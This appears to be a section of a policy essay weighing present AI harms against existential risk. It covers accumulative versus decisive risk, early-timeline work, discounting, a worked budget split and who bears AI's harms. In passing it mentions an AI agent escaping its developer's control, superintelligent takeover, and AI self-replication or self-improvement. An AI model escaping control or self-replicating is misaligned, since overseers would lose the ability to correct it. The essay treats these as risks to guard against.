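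Some measures address both near-term harm and longer-run risk. Incident reports, independent testers and protection for whistleblowers help against AI tools used for fraud as well as against an agent that escapes its developer's control. But remedies can also conflict. For example, keeping powerful models in a few hands hinders terrorists but concentrates power.

### Present harms that add up

The table's entry on surveillance is based on the assumption that a present harm can grow into a much larger one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. The paper contrasts two views of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the decisive view, the risk comes from a sudden event, such as a superintelligent AI system taking over. On the accumulative view, many smaller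 disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative view with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts, surveillance has discouraged dissent, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, while people who no longer trust any source of news can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though a society not already weakened by the earlier harms might have survived the blackouts.

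The two paths need different safeguards. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control over advanced AI, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, regulators in each sector would watch for growing weakness and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. The reply is that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weak evidence for permanent collapse because the world recovered. The 2040 story is also a thought experiment without probabilities, and its final shock is large enough to be catastrophic in almost any society.

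*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend, which is that present AI can make other existential risks worse, in addition to the harm it does now. For example, if AI leaves a country's citizens unable to tell real warnings from fake ones, the country will handle a pandemic badly, whatever its cause.

This raises the priority of work on some present harms. Suppose a form of disinformation does $10 billion of damage and also raises the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points. The added risk increases the expected loss by $5 billion, or half the direct damage. If the added risk were a tenth as large, it would increase the expected loss by only $0.5 billion. Nobody has measured such effects, so it would be a mistake to treat every social harm as a step towards extinction. There is a plausible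 path to permanent damage from surveillance that protects a ruler from being voted out, but not from a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

### Early scenarios and early work

Even people who care only about existential risk have to decide which dates to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that early scenarios deserve more effort than their probability alone suggests. If dangerous AI comes early, only people already working to reduce the risk can help, so each of them makes more difference than if it comes late, after many people have had decades to work on the problem.

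Cotton-Barratt compares human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with its arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). The chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty is assumed to rise with the logarithm of the work done on it. An extra researcher is then a tenth as useful on a problem that will get ten times as much work in total. The comparison is:

value of work on "soon" ÷ value of work on "later" = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of how well-aimed today's work is) × (total work "later" ÷ total work "soon")

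The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

A second version assumes that today's work attracts more work later, so the benefits of starting early compound. This gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favors the later scenario by a factor of about 1.5. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two versions and concludes only that both scenarios deserve attention, with a weak case for more work on the early one. The inputs were so uncertain that the first version gives about 0.12 with the lowest answer to each question and about 150 with the highest.

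Forecasters now consider early arrival much more likely than they did in 2015, which strengthens the case for working on that scenario. But many more people are now working on it, so adding another person helps less. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord says that governments, academics and civil society should still do more to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that specialists in AI risk may already have gone too far and be betting on early arrival.

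This argument favours neglected work on dangers that might come early, rather than work on present harms as such. Fraud and privacy are less neglected because regulators in many countries already work on them. Among the red lines, the argument favours limits on self-replication and self-improvement, which could matter within a few years and which no government has yet adopted.

The best time to work on a risk also depends on the kind of work. In a 2014 essay, Ord described people as "nearsighted" about time, because distant dangers are hard to see clearly and early research may be aimed at the wrong problem. He thought specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much now as later. But he thought work that corrects a mistaken plan, builds skills or recruits other people could be worth ten times as much if done early, because its benefits accumulate. He also favored starting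 early on work whose stages must be done in order. He later accepted Cotton-Barratt's argument as a further reason to do some specific research early.

For red lines, this is another reason to train inspectors before writing detailed rules for AI systems nobody has seen. In his essay, Ord assumed a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, so his advice to postpone specific research is less persuasive now. He still sees value in slow projects, though. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he accepted that work for short timelines was more concrete and more neglected, but wanted a balanced portfolio.

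### Discounting later harm

Economists usually give a future loss less weight than the same loss today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss five years away counts for 86% of its full value, one twenty years away for 55%, and one a century away for 5%. Most of the dates debated for AI harms are close enough that discounting matters much less than the probability and size of the harm.

The case for discounting is also stronger for money than for deaths. We can discount a future repair bill because money set aside for it can earn interest. It is harder to explain why a death in 2046 should matter less than a death today merely because it comes later. But some discount is reasonable even for deaths, because another disaster may strike first and make the preparations useless. Cotton-Barratt includes this chance in the discount rate.

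People who count future generations face the opposite problem, because a very long future can make any cause other than preventing extinction look trivial. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that such calculations often ignore the other risks humanity will face. Preventing extinction this century is worth less if something else is likely to cause it in the next.

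If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, people who survive this century can expect about five centuries, counting this one. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point then gains 0.05 centuries, or five years. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% in all later centuries, survivors can expect about a thousand centuries, and the same reduction gains a thousand years. *High risk, low reward* concludes that pessimism about humanity's prospects weakens the case for spending heavily on survival. A pessimist who wants to use the larger figure has to explain why the risk would fall so sharply after AI arrives.

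The case for red lines doesn't depend on this dispute. A 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive today means an expected loss of about eight million lives, without counting anyone born later.

### Dividing a budget

In an invented example, a government has $100 million to divide between two programmes. The first addresses a near-term harm that is 90% likely and would cost $10 billion. The second addresses a longer-run harm that is 2% likely and would cost $1,000 billion. Given the whole budget, the first programme would avert 20% of the loss, or $1.8 billion on average, and the second would avert 6% of the loss, or $1.2 billion on average.

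Without diminishing returns, all the money should go to the first programme. But suppose each programme's effect grows with the square root of its spending, so that four times the money does twice as much good. The best split is then proportional to the squares of 1.8 and 1.2, or $69 million for the first programme and $31 million for the second. Together they avert about $2.2 billion, more than either could with the whole budget. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

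| Change | Near-term programme | Longer-run programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | $69 million | $31 million |
| The large harm is 5% likely | $26 million | $74 million |
| The large harm is 0.5% likely | $97 million | $3 million |
| The whole budget would avert only 1% of the large harm | $99 million | $1 million |
| The large harm is 20 years away, discounted at 3% a year | $88 million | $12 million |
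| Others already spend $100 million on the near-term harm | $38 million | $62 million |
| The near-term programme could also avert up to 3% of the large harm | $80 million | $20 million |

The larger share of the money shifts from the near-term harm to the large harm when the chance of the large harm passes 3%. Informed people disagree about the chance of AI catastrophe by much more than the difference between 2% and 5%, so they can reach opposite priorities even if they have the same values. What others spend can also change which harm should get more, so a foundation may sensibly choose differently from a government. Discounting doesn't change the priority here, but it can in a closer case. If the large harm were 5% likely and 20 years away, discounting would raise the near-term share from $26 million to $54 million, making it the larger share.

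The row on effectiveness is the easiest to overlook. A danger can be enormous and still deserve little of the budget if nobody knows how to reduce it. People who want money for longer-run risks therefore need to show both that the danger is real and that a particular treaty or test would reduce it.

### Who bears the harm and who sets the priorities

A single budget obscures the fact that the people harmed by AI are often not the people who rank those harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that wealthy parties in the global North treat existential risk as the most important problem while being "ignorant of actual suffering". It cites misinformation in Kenya, which was already a problem before today's language models. It also criticizes those who put present harms first, arguing that their usual list of harms fails to capture what AI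 could do to poorer countries.

Measuring harm in money makes this worse. A $100 fraud costs someone who earns $1,000 a year 10% of their income, but someone who earns $50,000 only 0.2%. Policymakers who count both losses as $100 when they set budgets will neglect the first victim. Those who think governments should help the worst-off first would give losses like the first more weight, and so would spend more on reducing near-term harm in any country where people are poor.

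Poorer countries would also suffer from a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic would probably kill more people where there are fewer hospitals, so giving biological red lines a low priority wouldn't protect these countries. Many developing countries have put access to AI, which is neither side's priority, ahead of regulating it, so outsiders can't assume they want what campaigners against present harms want.

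As a remedy, participants at a Global Network Initiative meeting in Geneva proposed basing red lines on the knowledge of the communities affected. They also warned that some countries' institutions are much less able than others to hold anyone to account. A UN negotiation would give poorer countries a vote on the list of red lines, but it would be slow. The quickest way to limit AI self-improvement is probably a deal between the US and China, in which the rest of the world would have no say.
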